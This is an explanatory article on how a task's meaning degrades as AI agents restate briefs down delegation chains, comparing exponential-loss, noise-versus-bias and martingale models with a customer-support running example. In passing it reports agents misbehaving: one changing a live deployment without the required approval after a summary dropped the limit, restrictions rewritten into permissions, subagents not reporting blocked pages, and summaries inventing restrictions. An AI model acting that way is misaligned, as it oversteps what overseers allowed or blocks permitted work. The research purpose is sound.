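# How interpretive error builds up as a task is delegated through layers of AI agents: simple formal models compared

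## Delegation chains and what to measure in them

A delegation chain is a line of AI agents in which each agent receives a task from the one above it, interprets it, and restates it for the one below. An agent here is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps without a person directing each one. The *original objective* is what the person or body at the top of the chain wants done. A *brief* is the statement of the task that one agent hands to the next. A *layer* is an agent that receives, interprets and restates a brief, and the *depth* of the chain, n, is the number of restatements between the original objective and the work.

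Every restatement of a task can shift its meaning a little. The shift may be too small to notice between two neighbouring briefs and only show over five or ten. The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1964 that distortions accumulate as they pass through the levels of a bureaucracy. It seems natural to expect the same of AI agents, though how the error grows depends on its kind and on whether the layers correct it. If each layer loses a fixed share of the brief, what remains decays exponentially. Random misreadings partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the error from a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. If the layers correct the errors they inherit, the total can stay bounded however long the chain gets. Anyone deciding whether to add a layer needs to know which case applies.

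### How one agent briefs another

In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, the user talks to a main agent, which can start subagents for side tasks such as searching a large code base. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window (the text the model has in front of it), so it has no access to the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. It works from a summary of the task that the main agent writes. Most subagents also load the project's standing instruction files, but some built-in ones skip them, so a user who needs one of those to follow a particular rule has to repeat the rule when delegating.

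In Claude Code, subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. By the third layer, the user's request has been restated three times. As a workaround, Claude Code also offers forks, which are subagents that inherit the whole conversation so far. A fork needs no summary of the background, but its context includes the full conversation, and it cannot start further forks.

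Other systems isolate their subagents similarly. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. Its orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work, sends tasks to subagents that have no access to its conversation. The orchestrator can attach notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, with their counterexamples. If it leaves the list out, the subagent cannot know that the list exists.

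A single line of agents is a simplification. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange authority in layers from the human user through the operator, the orchestrator and the sub-agents to the tools, and point out that real delegation also branches and merges. The line is still the right place to start because every path from the top of a branching system to a piece of work is a line.

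### Why a handoff loses detail

A brief summarizes a source for a reader who has not seen it. The writer has to guess which details the reader will need, and the reader can't check that guess because nothing in the text shows what was left out. Better instructions to the writer help only to a point, because sensible requirements can conflict. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, the orchestrator is told to write a self-contained brief with the rationale, background, constraints, scope and acceptance criteria, but also to keep it concise.

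Delegation can distort a restriction as well as omit it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give the example of a coding rule, "do not delete outside auth", that turns into "clean up irrelevant files", so that a prohibition becomes a permission. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured a milder form of this by passing a fixed restriction that should have stopped the work to the next agent, either directly or after a rewrite. Direct passing preserved the restriction completely. Preservation fell to 65.8% when the rewrite was a summary that left an unresolved approval to the next agent, and also when the rewrite put a deadline ahead of the restriction.

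Agents also add assumptions when they delegate. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators sent factual questions to subagents with web search. One question was about the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*. The orchestrator assumed it was a film and wrote a brief asking for the film's release year. A subagent that followed this brief perfectly would still answer the wrong question.

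Forced delegation gave less accurate answers than a single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, more accurate answers in 10, and tied in one. The gap was mostly in questions about events after the models' training data ended, where single agents averaged 0.75 and delegating systems 0.66. On older facts, both averaged 0.77. This fits the idea that an orchestrator distorts a brief most when it fills in context it doesn't have. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of restatement, because Stojanovska and colleagues also found subagents that failed to report a blocked web page and orchestrators that overruled correct answers.

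If handoffs lose detail, the obvious remedy is fewer handoffs, and Anthropic has advised many of its business customers to take this approach since October 2026. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis recommends merging subagents back into one main agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. Companies tend to give each team its own subagent, so the system ends up copying the organisation chart and details get lost between agents. In comparisons across several deployments, the single agent often did better work, frequently at lower cost, and one customer measured roughly twice the speed.

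The article's evidence comes from unnamed customers of a company that offers its own migration kit. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a report from a German trade site, notes that the article is also advertising. The report also highlights a case from the article in which folding did harm. A customer-support system got faster, but its main agent began answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist.

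Anthropic still recommends subagents where an overfull context measurably degrades a single agent's performance, where tasks can run in parallel, and where one agent struggles to pick the right tools or has conflicting instructions. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, compares badly divided systems to a game of telephone and suggests splitting work only where the parts need little of each other's context. Large jobs will often meet one of these conditions, so choosing the depth of a chain takes care and some idea of how much error each further layer adds.

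### Restating a task and carrying out many steps

Much of the evidence about long AI workflows comes from single jobs with many steps rather than from delegation. The two are easy to confuse because errors build up in both. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of agent relays, cites work on repeated machine translation and work on errors across successive tool calls under a single heading. When an agent edits a file repeatedly, the damage accumulates in the file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that even the frontier models tested degraded documents by 25% on average over 20 interactions. When a series of agents restate a task, errors accumulate in the description of what is wanted, so the last agent can follow its instructions flawlessly and still do the wrong work.

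Claude Code can run subagents in sequence or nest them. A user can ask the main agent to run several in sequence, and each one reports back to the main agent, which then briefs the next. The main agent has the user's request in its own conversation, so every brief has a depth of one, however many subagents take part. With nested subagents, the second brief is based on the first, and the third on the second.

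The text the writer works from is therefore what matters, and the number of agents is a poor guide to it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which agents took turns in a simulated world and each left a note for its successor. A chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent stood after four turns. Changing the agent did no harm in itself, and the length limit on the notes explained only part of the loss. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous one, and most of it was recovered when the writer could read the full record instead.

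A loss rate from a long editing job is therefore weak evidence about a chain of briefs. It may indicate the shape of the curve, but there is little reason to expect the same numbers.

### A running example

Suppose the director of a company wants to cut the cost of customer support by 10% without lengthening waits or refusing refunds. The director gives the order to an AI agent, and it passes through five layers before it reaches the agents that answer customers. Written out in full, the order is a brief of 20 *items*, each a separable requirement such as a limit, a deadline or an exception. The savings target, the rule on waiting times and the rule on refunds are three of these items. The other seventeen include the date by which the savings must show and the customers whose contracts promise a human reply.

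Suppose a delegation chain starts with the instruction "No refused refunds." This becomes "keep refunds within policy" at the second layer and "apply the refund policy strictly" at the fourth. Each version is a defensible paraphrase of the one before, but agents following the last one would refuse refunds.

Three numbers describe the layers. *Fidelity*, f, is the probability that an item survives one restatement intact, here 0.95. *Noise*, σ, is the typical size of a layer's random misreading, which averages to zero over many restatements. It is also the unit of measurement, so σ = 1. *Bias*, b, is the part of a layer's error that points the same way every time, here 0.2. These values are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

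### Three measures of the same chain

The simplest measure is the share of items that survive. If each layer keeps 95% of what it receives and no later layer restores what an earlier one lost, about 77% of the items are left after five layers, or between 15 and 16 of the 20. By this measure the chain looks mediocre but usable.

*Signed deviation*, x, measures how far a brief has moved from the original objective, and in which direction. In the example, zero is the director's balance between savings and service, and positive values mean more pressure to save. Each layer shifts the brief towards saving by 0.2 on average, so if every layer passes on what it inherits, the average deviation after five layers is 1.0. Random misreadings add a spread around that average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Because the spread is larger than the average drift, about a third of such chains would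 end up with less pressure to save than the director intended, if the noise follows a bell curve.

The strictest measure is the probability that all 20 items arrive intact. If items fail independently, this probability is 36% after one layer and 0.6% after five, or about one chain in 170.

| Measure | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items surviving | 95% | 77% | 60% | exponential decay |
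| Average signed deviation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | linear growth |
| Random spread of the deviation | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | growth with the square root of depth |
| Probability that nothing is wrong | 36% | 0.6% | 0.004% | exponential decay at 20 times the rate |

Two engineers could therefore disagree about how errors grow in this chain and both be right. Going from five layers to ten doubles the average deviation, raises the random spread by about 40%, and makes a perfect brief about 170 times rarer. The choice of measure has to come before the choice of model, and it depends on how the errors affect the work. If each requirement has value by itself, the surviving share is a fair summary. For a cost target that can drift up or down, signed deviation is the right measure, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one missed item makes the whole result unusable, as with a legal condition,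 only the last row of the table matters.

Published figures don't always make clear whether they measure the share of the intent that survives or the probability that all of it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supposes that each handoff preserves the principal's intent with probability 0.97 and concludes that a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of the original intent, and a chain of ten 26.3%. The arithmetic is right, but the premise is a probability of keeping the intent and the conclusion is a share of it. The probability and the expected share are equal for a single item. For a brief of 20 independent items, each with a 97% chance of surviving each handoff, the expected share after five layers is 86%, but the probability that nothing is wrong is under 5%. A reader who took 14.1% as the risk of any error in that brief would greatly underestimate the risk.

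Averages can hide a similar gap. Stojanovska and colleagues calculate the share of correct answers within each request, then average over requests. A system could score 0.66 by getting about two-thirds of the answers right in every request, or by getting every answer right in about two-thirds of the requests and none right in the rest.

Each measure also leaves something out. The surviving share misses additions, so an orchestrator that keeps a book's title but adds that it is a film loses no items by a simple count. This measure also needs a rule for items that weaken without disappearing, such as a "must" that becomes "should if possible". Signed deviation covers only the chosen scale, so a brief that has lost its deadline can still score exactly zero on a scale between savings and service. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) goes item by item because its system records the user's requirements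 separately, signs each one, and checks the final decision against them. Someone has to write the items down before the system can do this.

### The general recursion

For signed deviation, one equation covers noise, bias and correction together. Let x(k) be the deviation after k layers, with x(0) = 0 for the original objective. Then

x(k+1) = λ·x(k) + b + noise

The next layer receives the deviation x(k), passes on a share λ of it, and adds its own error, which consists of the bias b and a random misreading of typical size σ. λ is called the *contraction factor*.

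- With λ below 1, each layer removes part of what it inherits, and the typical deviation stays bounded.
- With λ equal to 1, each layer passes on everything it inherits, and the errors add up.
- With λ above 1, each layer exaggerates what it inherits, and the deviation grows faster and faster.

The table's deviation figures assume λ = 1. For example, a layer that receives a brief with a deviation of 2 passes on an average deviation of 2.2 if λ is 1, but 1.2 if λ is 0.5, with the same bias in both cases. The surviving share follows a simpler rule, s(k+1) = f·s(k), starting from s(0) = 1, under which lost items cannot return.

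## Modelling a fixed share lost at each layer

The rule s(k+1) = f·s(k) has a simple solution. The first layer leaves a share f of the items, the second leaves a share f of that, or f², and after n layers the surviving share is

s(n) = fⁿ

To find the depth at which half of the items have gone, set fⁿ equal to ½ and take logarithms, which gives

n(half) = ln 2 / (−ln f)

For f = 0.95, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.0513, or about 13.5 layers. Starting from any layer, the share left halves over the next 13.5. For small losses, the half-life is roughly 0.7 divided by the loss per layer, which here gives 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 layers.

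| Fidelity per layer | Left after 5 layers | Left after 10 layers | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 69 layers |
| 0.97 | 86% | 74% | 22.8 layers |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 13.5 layers |
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 6.6 layers |
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 3.1 layers |

Small differences in f have a large effect over many layers. If f is known only to lie between 0.93 and 0.97, the share of items that survives ten layers could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. The formula also gives the fidelity needed to meet a target. Keeping 90% of the items over five layers requires a fidelity of about 0.979 at each layer, and over ten layers about 0.99.

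Each layer drops 5% of the items it receives, but later layers receive fewer items, so the number lost per layer shrinks with depth. On average, the first layer removes one of the director's 20 items, and the tenth removes about 0.6 of an item. A plot of the surviving items therefore flattens out, which can be misread as a sign that later layers are more careful.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the same f by itself n times is right only if every layer is equally careful and no layer's losses depend on what happened above it. The formula also makes the loss proportional to what remains. If a layer that receives 20 items drops one on average, a layer that receives 10 drops half of one. Finally, the formula assumes that no layer recovers lost items, either by guessing what is missing from its brief or by looking at the original objective.

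The assumption that every layer loses the same share is the easiest of these to drop. If the layers differ, the surviving share is the product of their fidelities, whatever their order. Four layers at 0.99 and one at 0.80 keep about 77%, as do five layers at 0.95. Someone who measures only at the end of the chain therefore can't tell whether to improve every layer a little or replace one bad one.

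Proportional loss is a strong assumption, because the loss rate can change from layer to layer. Suppose a length limit restricts each brief to 12 items. The first layer cuts the director's 20 items to 12, and later layers have no reason to cut more, so the surviving share drops once and then stays flat. The loss rate can also rise along the chain if a garbled brief is harder to restate than a clear one. In that case, fⁿ overestimates the surviving share.

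AI relays come closest to this model when each agent works only from the text its parent wrote. Nested Claude subagents that aren't forks are close to this, since a parent passes them only a prompt, as Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains. If each subagent uses the same language model and the same instructions for writing prompts, a constant f is a reasonable first guess. Independence is more doubtful, because copies of one model may miss the same things.

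Most subagents load the project's instruction file, which is an important departure from the model's assumptions. A requirement in that file reaches every layer directly and doesn't decay, so the surviving share levels off instead of falling towards zero. Developers can switch the file off for a given agent, which saves context but brings the chain closer to pure fⁿ. A subagent with the messaging tool can also contact other named agents in the session, and could in principle ask them about anything unclear.

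When Anthropic first allowed subagents to start their own subagents, it capped chains at five levels. It said the cap was meant to prevent runaway trees of agents working at once, so the cap is not evidence that five levels of delegation preserve a task's meaning.

### Control loss in firms

Economists used this model long before AI agents existed. Williamson used it in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms don't grow without limit. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn revisit the argument in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015) and quote its central definition, in which control is "the fraction α of the intentions of a superior effectively satisfied by a subordinate". A firm with L levels has L − 1 links between its top and its production workers, so if every link has the same α, the top's control over the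 work is α^(L−1), which is fⁿ with f = α and n = L − 1.

The limit to size comes from comparing how output and wages grow. Let each manager have s subordinates. An extra level multiplies the number of production workers by s, but it multiplies useful output only by αs, because every worker is now one link further from the top. Net revenue is

(P − r)·(αs)^(L−1) − w·s^L / (s − β)

where P is the price of a unit of output, r its cost apart from wages, w a production worker's wage, and β the ratio of pay between one level and the level below. The first term grows by a factor of αs per level and the second by a factor of s. As α is below 1, the wage bill must catch up in the end.

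The size at which net revenue peaks depends heavily on α. In an invented example, each manager has five subordinates, pay rises by half at each level, and the margin P − r is three times a production worker's wage. Net revenue then peaks at seven levels and 15,625 production workers if α = 0.9, but at four levels and 125 workers if α = 0.8, and it has no peak if α = 1.

An earlier model by Martin Beckmann had found that administrative costs grow roughly in line with the size of the firm, which gives the firm no reason to stop growing. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, the new result was that control loss produces a finite best size even then. Canbäck's *Limits of Firm Size* (1997) adds that this holds even if the prices of labour and materials don't rise.

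Later economists disputed the conclusion. Goubko and Mishin cite a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian in which profit keeps rising with size despite control loss, and work by Calvo and Wellisz in which the limit depends on how superiors monitor their subordinates. Williamson's own later account, as Canbäck summarises it, treats distorted communication as one of four disadvantages of size, along with insulated managers, weaker moral involvement and poor incentives. The formula for control loss may therefore accurately describe a chain of command without determining how large a firm should be. Similarly, a layer of AI agents that loses 5% of the brief may be worth adding if it puts enough additional agents to work.

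Williamson's evidence that α is below 1 came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had texts and drawings passed along a chain of people. A drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after 18 copies. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few reproductions, which fits a model of lost items. But Bartlett also found that opinions and conclusions were often reversed, and the model can only count a reversal as a missing item. An agent that acts on a reversed instruction may do more harm than one that never received the instruction.

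### Two objections to the model

The assumption that lost items stay lost has had critics since at least 1980. Williamson assumed that later levels do not systematically compensate for earlier losses, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this with an example. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, the worker has 85.5% of the original. They argue that it would be odd if the garbled 10% arrived correctly. This argument is convincing if the worker knows nothing else about the job, but an agent with a good idea of what such briefs usually contain might sometimes restore a missing item by guessing.

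Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller had proposed that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain and that effective monitoring can shrink them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call linear growth illogical, because a constant rate of correct transmission can only act on what is still correct. Their objection holds for the share of items that survive intact, but Marris and Mueller treat a message as a number and its error as a signed difference. Signed errors can add up linearly while the share of intact items decays exponentially, as happens in the director's chain. Over a few layers, the linear and exponential curves are close. At f = 0.95, adding up the losses gives 25% after five layers, compared with an exact figure of 23%, but after ten layers the figures are 50% and 40%.

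The objection to monitoring, that no copy can be more faithful than its original, holds for a layer that has only its own copy to go on. It doesn't rule out correction in general, because a superior who also watches the work has a second source of information.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn question whether α stays constant. They simulated one superior and one subordinate over 100 rounds of decisions. The superior's orders depended on the subordinate's reports, the reports depended on the superior's requests, and every message was randomly garbled to some extent. As long as the quality of the reports was proportional to the quality of the requests, control wavered but didn't collapse. They considered this proportionality unrealistic and raised the quality of the requests to the power of 1.2, so that poor requests did disproportionate damage. Control then collapsed suddenly and permanently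 in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when the simulation ran for longer.

They changed the exponent after the first version failed to collapse, so the simulation is weak evidence about real organisations, and they accept that it proves nothing. It is more useful as a warning about assuming proportional loss, because a modest departure from that assumption was enough to turn a stable relationship into one that fails without notice.

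### Why one fidelity may not fit a whole brief

Evidence from human organisations also casts doubt on using a single f for everything in a brief. An analysis of 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments compared two ways of controlling work. Output control judges people by their results, while behaviour control sets rules and procedures and enforces them through supervision. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next.

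The proposed explanation is that local conditions determine how closely a manager supervises. If so, behaviour control doesn't decay on its way down, because each level sets it afresh. The questionnaires covered people's styles of control, not the wording of instructions, so they don't provide a value of f for AI agents. But they give reason to doubt that a target and a rule of conduct are preserved equally well from layer to layer.

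Suppose that ten of the director's 20 items concern results, such as the savings target, and have a fidelity of 0.99. The other ten concern conduct, such as the rule on refunds, and have a fidelity of 0.91. The average is 0.95, as before. After ten layers about 13 items survive, compared with the 12 predicted using a single f, so the total hardly shows the difference between the two groups. But about nine of the ten items on results survive, compared with only about four of the ten on conduct. The instructions that reach the bottom layer would very probably still include the 10% savings target, but more likely than not they would have lost the rule against refusing refunds to meet it.

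Anyone who can sort a brief's items into kinds should therefore estimate a separate fidelity for each kind. A mixed brief also loses items more slowly than a single exponential curve with the same initial loss, because the fragile items are lost first. This may be one reason fidelity in measured chains often falls more slowly than fⁿ.

### Assumed and measured values for AI agents

Some published values of f for AI chains are assumptions, such as the 3% loss per handoff in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The book calls its calculation a conceptual model and lists how such losses compound along real chains as an open research question. At a 3% loss per handoff, half the intent would be gone after about 23 handoffs.

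The book's account of where the loss comes from is more useful than the number. It finds three sources: the principal can't write the objective out completely, the agent acts on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees results but not the reasoning behind them. Economists usually attribute losses from delegation to the agent's own interests, but the book assumes that AI agents have none. One remedy it proposes is to give each agent no more authority than the agent above it. This limits the damage from a bad brief but doesn't restore what the brief is missing. An agent without the power to refuse refunds can't refuse them, however its brief has changed, but it may still make customers wait.

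*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates from data that an agent understands a brief with probability 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen is misunderstood. The paper uses this value as one term in a formula for how many findings survive in a tree of agents. The data come from MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Each run has labels for fourteen kinds of failure, and 53% of the runs have at least one label from the group for misalignment between agents.

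Those labels apply to whole runs. To relate them to the fidelity of the brief at each handoff, He counted the handoffs in each trace, h, and assumed that each brief fails independently with probability q. A run then avoids misalignment with probability (1 − q)^h, which is the fixed-share formula again.

The fidelity estimate is very sensitive to the number of handoffs counted. An early version of the counting program found only one handoff in a typical run of MetaGPT, one of the frameworks (software for running several agents together) in the collection, but the correct count is four. With 63% of MetaGPT's runs misaligned, the wrong count would have put the fidelity of a brief at 0.37. Excluding two frameworks, one because its logs rarely showed which agent was speaking and one because it had no briefs between agents, left 1,012 usable traces.

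Even a correct count leaves a problem, because a run can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of briefs. If MetaGPT's failures all came from its four handoffs, the fidelity of a brief would be about 0.78. But MetaGPT might also fail often for some other reason and lose very little in its briefs. As nearly all its runs have four handoffs, they can't separate these explanations. The solution was to give each framework its own baseline rate of failure:

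P(misaligned) = 1 − (1 − baseline)·(1 − q)^h

Only differences in h between runs of the same framework now determine q. In the fitted model, MetaGPT has a baseline of 0.525, which accounts for most of its failures.

This is also why the estimate rests largely on one framework. Three of the five in the sample, including MetaGPT, have too little variation in h to help. In a fourth, ChatDev, failures rise with the number of handoffs, but the rise could be due to chance. Only Magentic shows a clear rise, in 195 runs with a median of 17 handoffs and a maximum of 41. All the runs were benchmark tests, not work for real users.

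The 95% interval runs from 0.935 to 0.960, but the estimate varies more than this with the choice of method. It falls to 0.900 without separate baselines and rises to 0.977 with a narrower definition of misalignment that covers only derailed tasks and ignored input. The half-loss depth is about 7 handoffs in the first case and about 30 in the second, compared with 11 for the main estimate.

He identifies two biases and argues that both make delegation look worse than it is. A run that is going wrong tends to loop and log more handoffs, so some handoffs result from the failure rather than cause it. The formula for trees also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the subagent usually returns something usable. On this view 0.939 is a lower bound. That holds only if the labels are complete. If a brief omits a requirement and the trace has no label for the omission, the brief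 counts as understood, which raises the estimate.

Using 0.939 as the fidelity of each item in fⁿ would leave 73% of the items after five layers. But He's number applies to whole briefs, each counted as either a success or a failure. If a brief of 20 independent items arrives fully intact with probability 0.939, each item has a fidelity of about 0.997, and 98% of the items survive five layers. Neither reading is quite right, since a brief can lose a minor item without going off target. The count of handoffs also includes every brief in a run, whether or not it restates an earlier one, so ten handoffs may be ten separate briefs from one orchestrator. The estimate is best used as a rough value for a single handoff. Finding out how losses compound with depth requires measurements from a chain in which each brief is a copy of the last.

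## Separating random noise from steady bias

Counting surviving items treats every change to a brief as a loss, whereas signed deviation lets errors in opposite directions cancel. With a contraction factor of 1, its recursion becomes

x(k+1) = x(k) + b + noise

Starting from x(0) = 0, the deviation after n layers is

x(n) = b·n + the sum of n random misreadings

Without noise, only the first term is left, and the deviation grows linearly.

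The noise term grows more slowly because misreadings partly cancel. If the first two layers' misreadings are e₁ and e₂, the square of their sum is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. Each of the first two terms averages σ², and the third averages zero if the misreadings are independent. The variance of the sum is therefore 2σ² after two layers and nσ² after n. Its square root, σ√n, is the typical size of the deviation, which is twice as large after four layers as after one, and ten times as large after a hundred.

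With both kinds of error present, the mean squared error is

n²b² + nσ²

The two terms are equal when n = (σ/b)², the *crossover depth*. Noise contributes more error until the chain reaches this depth, after which bias contributes more. The director's chain has σ = 1 and b = 0.2, so its crossover depth is 25 layers. If b were 0.5, the crossover depth would be 4 layers.

| Depth | Total bias (b = 0.2) | Spread from noise | Typical total error | Bias share of squared error, b = 0.2 | Bias share, b = 0.5 |
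|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 17% | 56% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 29% | 71% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 50% | 86% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 22.4 | 80% | 96% |

Comparing a chain's length with the crossover depth shows which error is more worth reducing. In the five-layer chain, removing the bias would reduce the typical error only from 2.4 to 2.2, while halving the noise would reduce it to 1.5. At 100 layers, removing the bias would cut the error from 22.4 to 10, while halving the noise would barely help.

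### Why short tests miss a small bias

Suppose an engineer tests one layer on many briefs and records the size of each restatement's error but not its direction. The typical error is 1.00 without bias and 1.02 with a bias of 0.2. An ordinary test would not detect this 2% difference, yet the same bias accounts for most of the squared error in a chain of 100 layers.

Recording the direction of each misreading helps because random misreadings then average out. The average of m tests has a standard error of σ/√m. For 20 tests this is 0.22, slightly more than the bias of 0.2, and a conventional significance test would detect the bias only about one time in seven. Detecting it with 80% probability requires about 8(σ/b)² tests, or eight times the crossover depth, which is about 200 tests for a bias of 0.2 and about 30 for a bias of 0.5. Testing whole chains doesn't reduce the number of handoffs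 needed, because measuring a 20-layer chain at its end gives only as much information about b as testing 20 separate handoffs.

An average over many briefs can also hide a persistent error. Suppose a layer pushes half of all briefs 0.5 towards saving and the other half 0.5 towards service. Its average bias is zero, but the error in every chain grows linearly with the number of layers. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of consistency in language models' probability estimates, separates the two kinds of error by asking the same question in three wordings. Scatter among the answers measures noise, and an error that remains under every wording is persistent. The same design would work for briefs if each one were restated several ways and its results analysed separately.

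### What the additive models assume about AI relays

Both models assume that a layer neither pulls a brief back towards the original objective nor pushes it towards wording of its own. Experiments with repeated rewriting cast doubt on this. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), language models rewrote sentences 50 times in a row. When they always chose the most probable next word, the text usually settled within a few steps into one fixed version or a short cycle of near-paraphrases. Random sampling delayed this. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) compared successive paraphrases with the original text. For most models, the similarity dropped at first and then roughly held, whereas a random walk would have kept moving away. But agents that delegate also select and add material, which paraphrasers don't have to do, so real briefs may move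 further from the original.

The square-root law also assumes that each layer's misreadings are independent of the others'. Copies of one language model may misread in the same way, and noise that all the layers share behaves like bias. The most obvious source of independent noise is random sampling of words. Ambiguous wording is another, because different runs can read the same sentence differently.

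Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested how much models' answers vary without ambiguity by asking each model 175 short, clear questions 20 times each. Most of the questions had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Much of the noise in a relay may therefore come from ambiguous briefs, and clearer wording could reduce it. Noise from ambiguity may also grow more slowly than √n, because once a layer has picked one reading and written it down plainly, the layers below don't have to guess.

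Under the linear law, every layer adds the same amount of error in the same direction. A habit of simplifying could have this effect at first, but the drift should slow down as the brief runs out of exceptions to drop.

Simplifying is nonetheless the best-documented source of bias. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. These models are now old, but summaries that leave out qualifications can be expected to err in this direction.

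Leaving out a limit on what an agent may do shifts the brief towards action. In an example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent had to prepare the recovery of a failed software deployment and wait for the release owner before changing anything. The agent changed the live system without permission when its summary kept the goal but left out the limit, whereas the same model stopped and asked when the limit was included. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* found that 97.2% of binding restrictions lost their force over a simulated series of compressions. However, every task in that experiment began with a valid restriction, so the experiment could measure how often restrictions weakened but could not detect invented ones.

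Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for errors towards both caution and action. Agents running on small open-weight models summarized their own work for a successor that had no other record of the task. On new tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that the record didn't support. Unsupported approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These are lower bounds because the AI readers checked only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Invented restrictions can make a successor too cautious, while lost ones can make it too ready to act, so the net direction has to be measured.

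Chu also traced part of the error to a sentence in the instructions that agents in every run shared, "Some actions need approval." On new tasks, replacing it with a sentence about where such requirements come from cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%. If all the layers in a relay have the same instructions, such a sentence could add a bias at every handoff, and editing those instructions once could remove it.

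A preference for what is easy to measure is another plausible source of bias, though the evidence for it is thinner. Each layer can copy and check the director's 10% savings target, but "without lengthening waits" doesn't specify which waits count or how to measure them. If layers keep the number and soften the condition on waits, every restatement moves the brief towards saving.

### A martingale analysis of tool-using agents

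Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, derived a result that resembles the two additive laws combined. They studied a single agent making a series of calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Their measure gives each response a distortion score Δ between 0 and 1. The score combines a comparison of the facts in the response with a reference set and a numerical measure of how similar the two are in meaning. Total distortion after T calls is the sum

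D(T) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)

The expected total grows at most linearly, and with high probability the actual total exceeds the expected total by at most an amount of order √T. The proof tracks a forecast of the final total, updated after every call. This forecast is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, because it already includes any predictable change.

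Fan and colleagues then assume that the influence of one response on later ones shrinks by a factor β at each step. In a chain without branches, a single response can therefore move the forecast by at most 1 + C, where C = α/(1 − β) and α, which is at most 1, sets the initial strength of the influence. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about martingales with bounded steps, then gives

P( D(T) − E[D(T)] ≥ (1 + C)·√(2T·ln(1/η)) ) ≤ η

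The square root arises for much the same reason as in σ√n: surprises at different steps partly cancel.

The experiments used three small language models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with tools that always returned the same answer to the same query. In the main test, each model ran 50 chains of ten calls. Total distortion averaged 5.26 for Qwen and 4.92 for Llama, or about 0.5 per call. Distortion per call stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 in chains of up to 60 calls, although the longest runs had only six chains per setting.

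The linear growth is largely built into the measure. Distortion scores are never negative, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel when the scores are added. An agent whose tenth response was exactly as good as its first would still produce a straight line. The director's chain would also produce one without any bias. If the noise follows a bell curve, the total size of the misreadings grows by about 0.8 per layer, even though the average signed deviation stays at zero. The linear trend is therefore not evidence of bias. The constant rate is more informative because it means that later responses were about as distorted as early ones.

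The experiments also tested the bound only weakly. With β = 0.7 and α = 1, the bound for ten calls at the 5% level is about 33 above the expected total, although the total can't exceed 10. Fan and colleagues therefore compared their results with tighter, calibrated limits. For Qwen the limit was 9.15, still close to the maximum of 10.

The distortion score is hard to interpret as a measure of lost meaning. Using only similarity of meaning instead of matching facts lowered the score by about 80%, because fact matching penalizes harmless paraphrases. The appendix also describes the reference as a response generated at low temperature, which reduces randomness. If the same model wrote the reference and the response being scored, a mistake it always makes would not count as distortion.

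Fan and colleagues advise re-grounding, which means checking against an authoritative source, about every nine steps. The number comes from asking when the influence of an error falls below 5%:

steps = ln(0.05) / ln(β)

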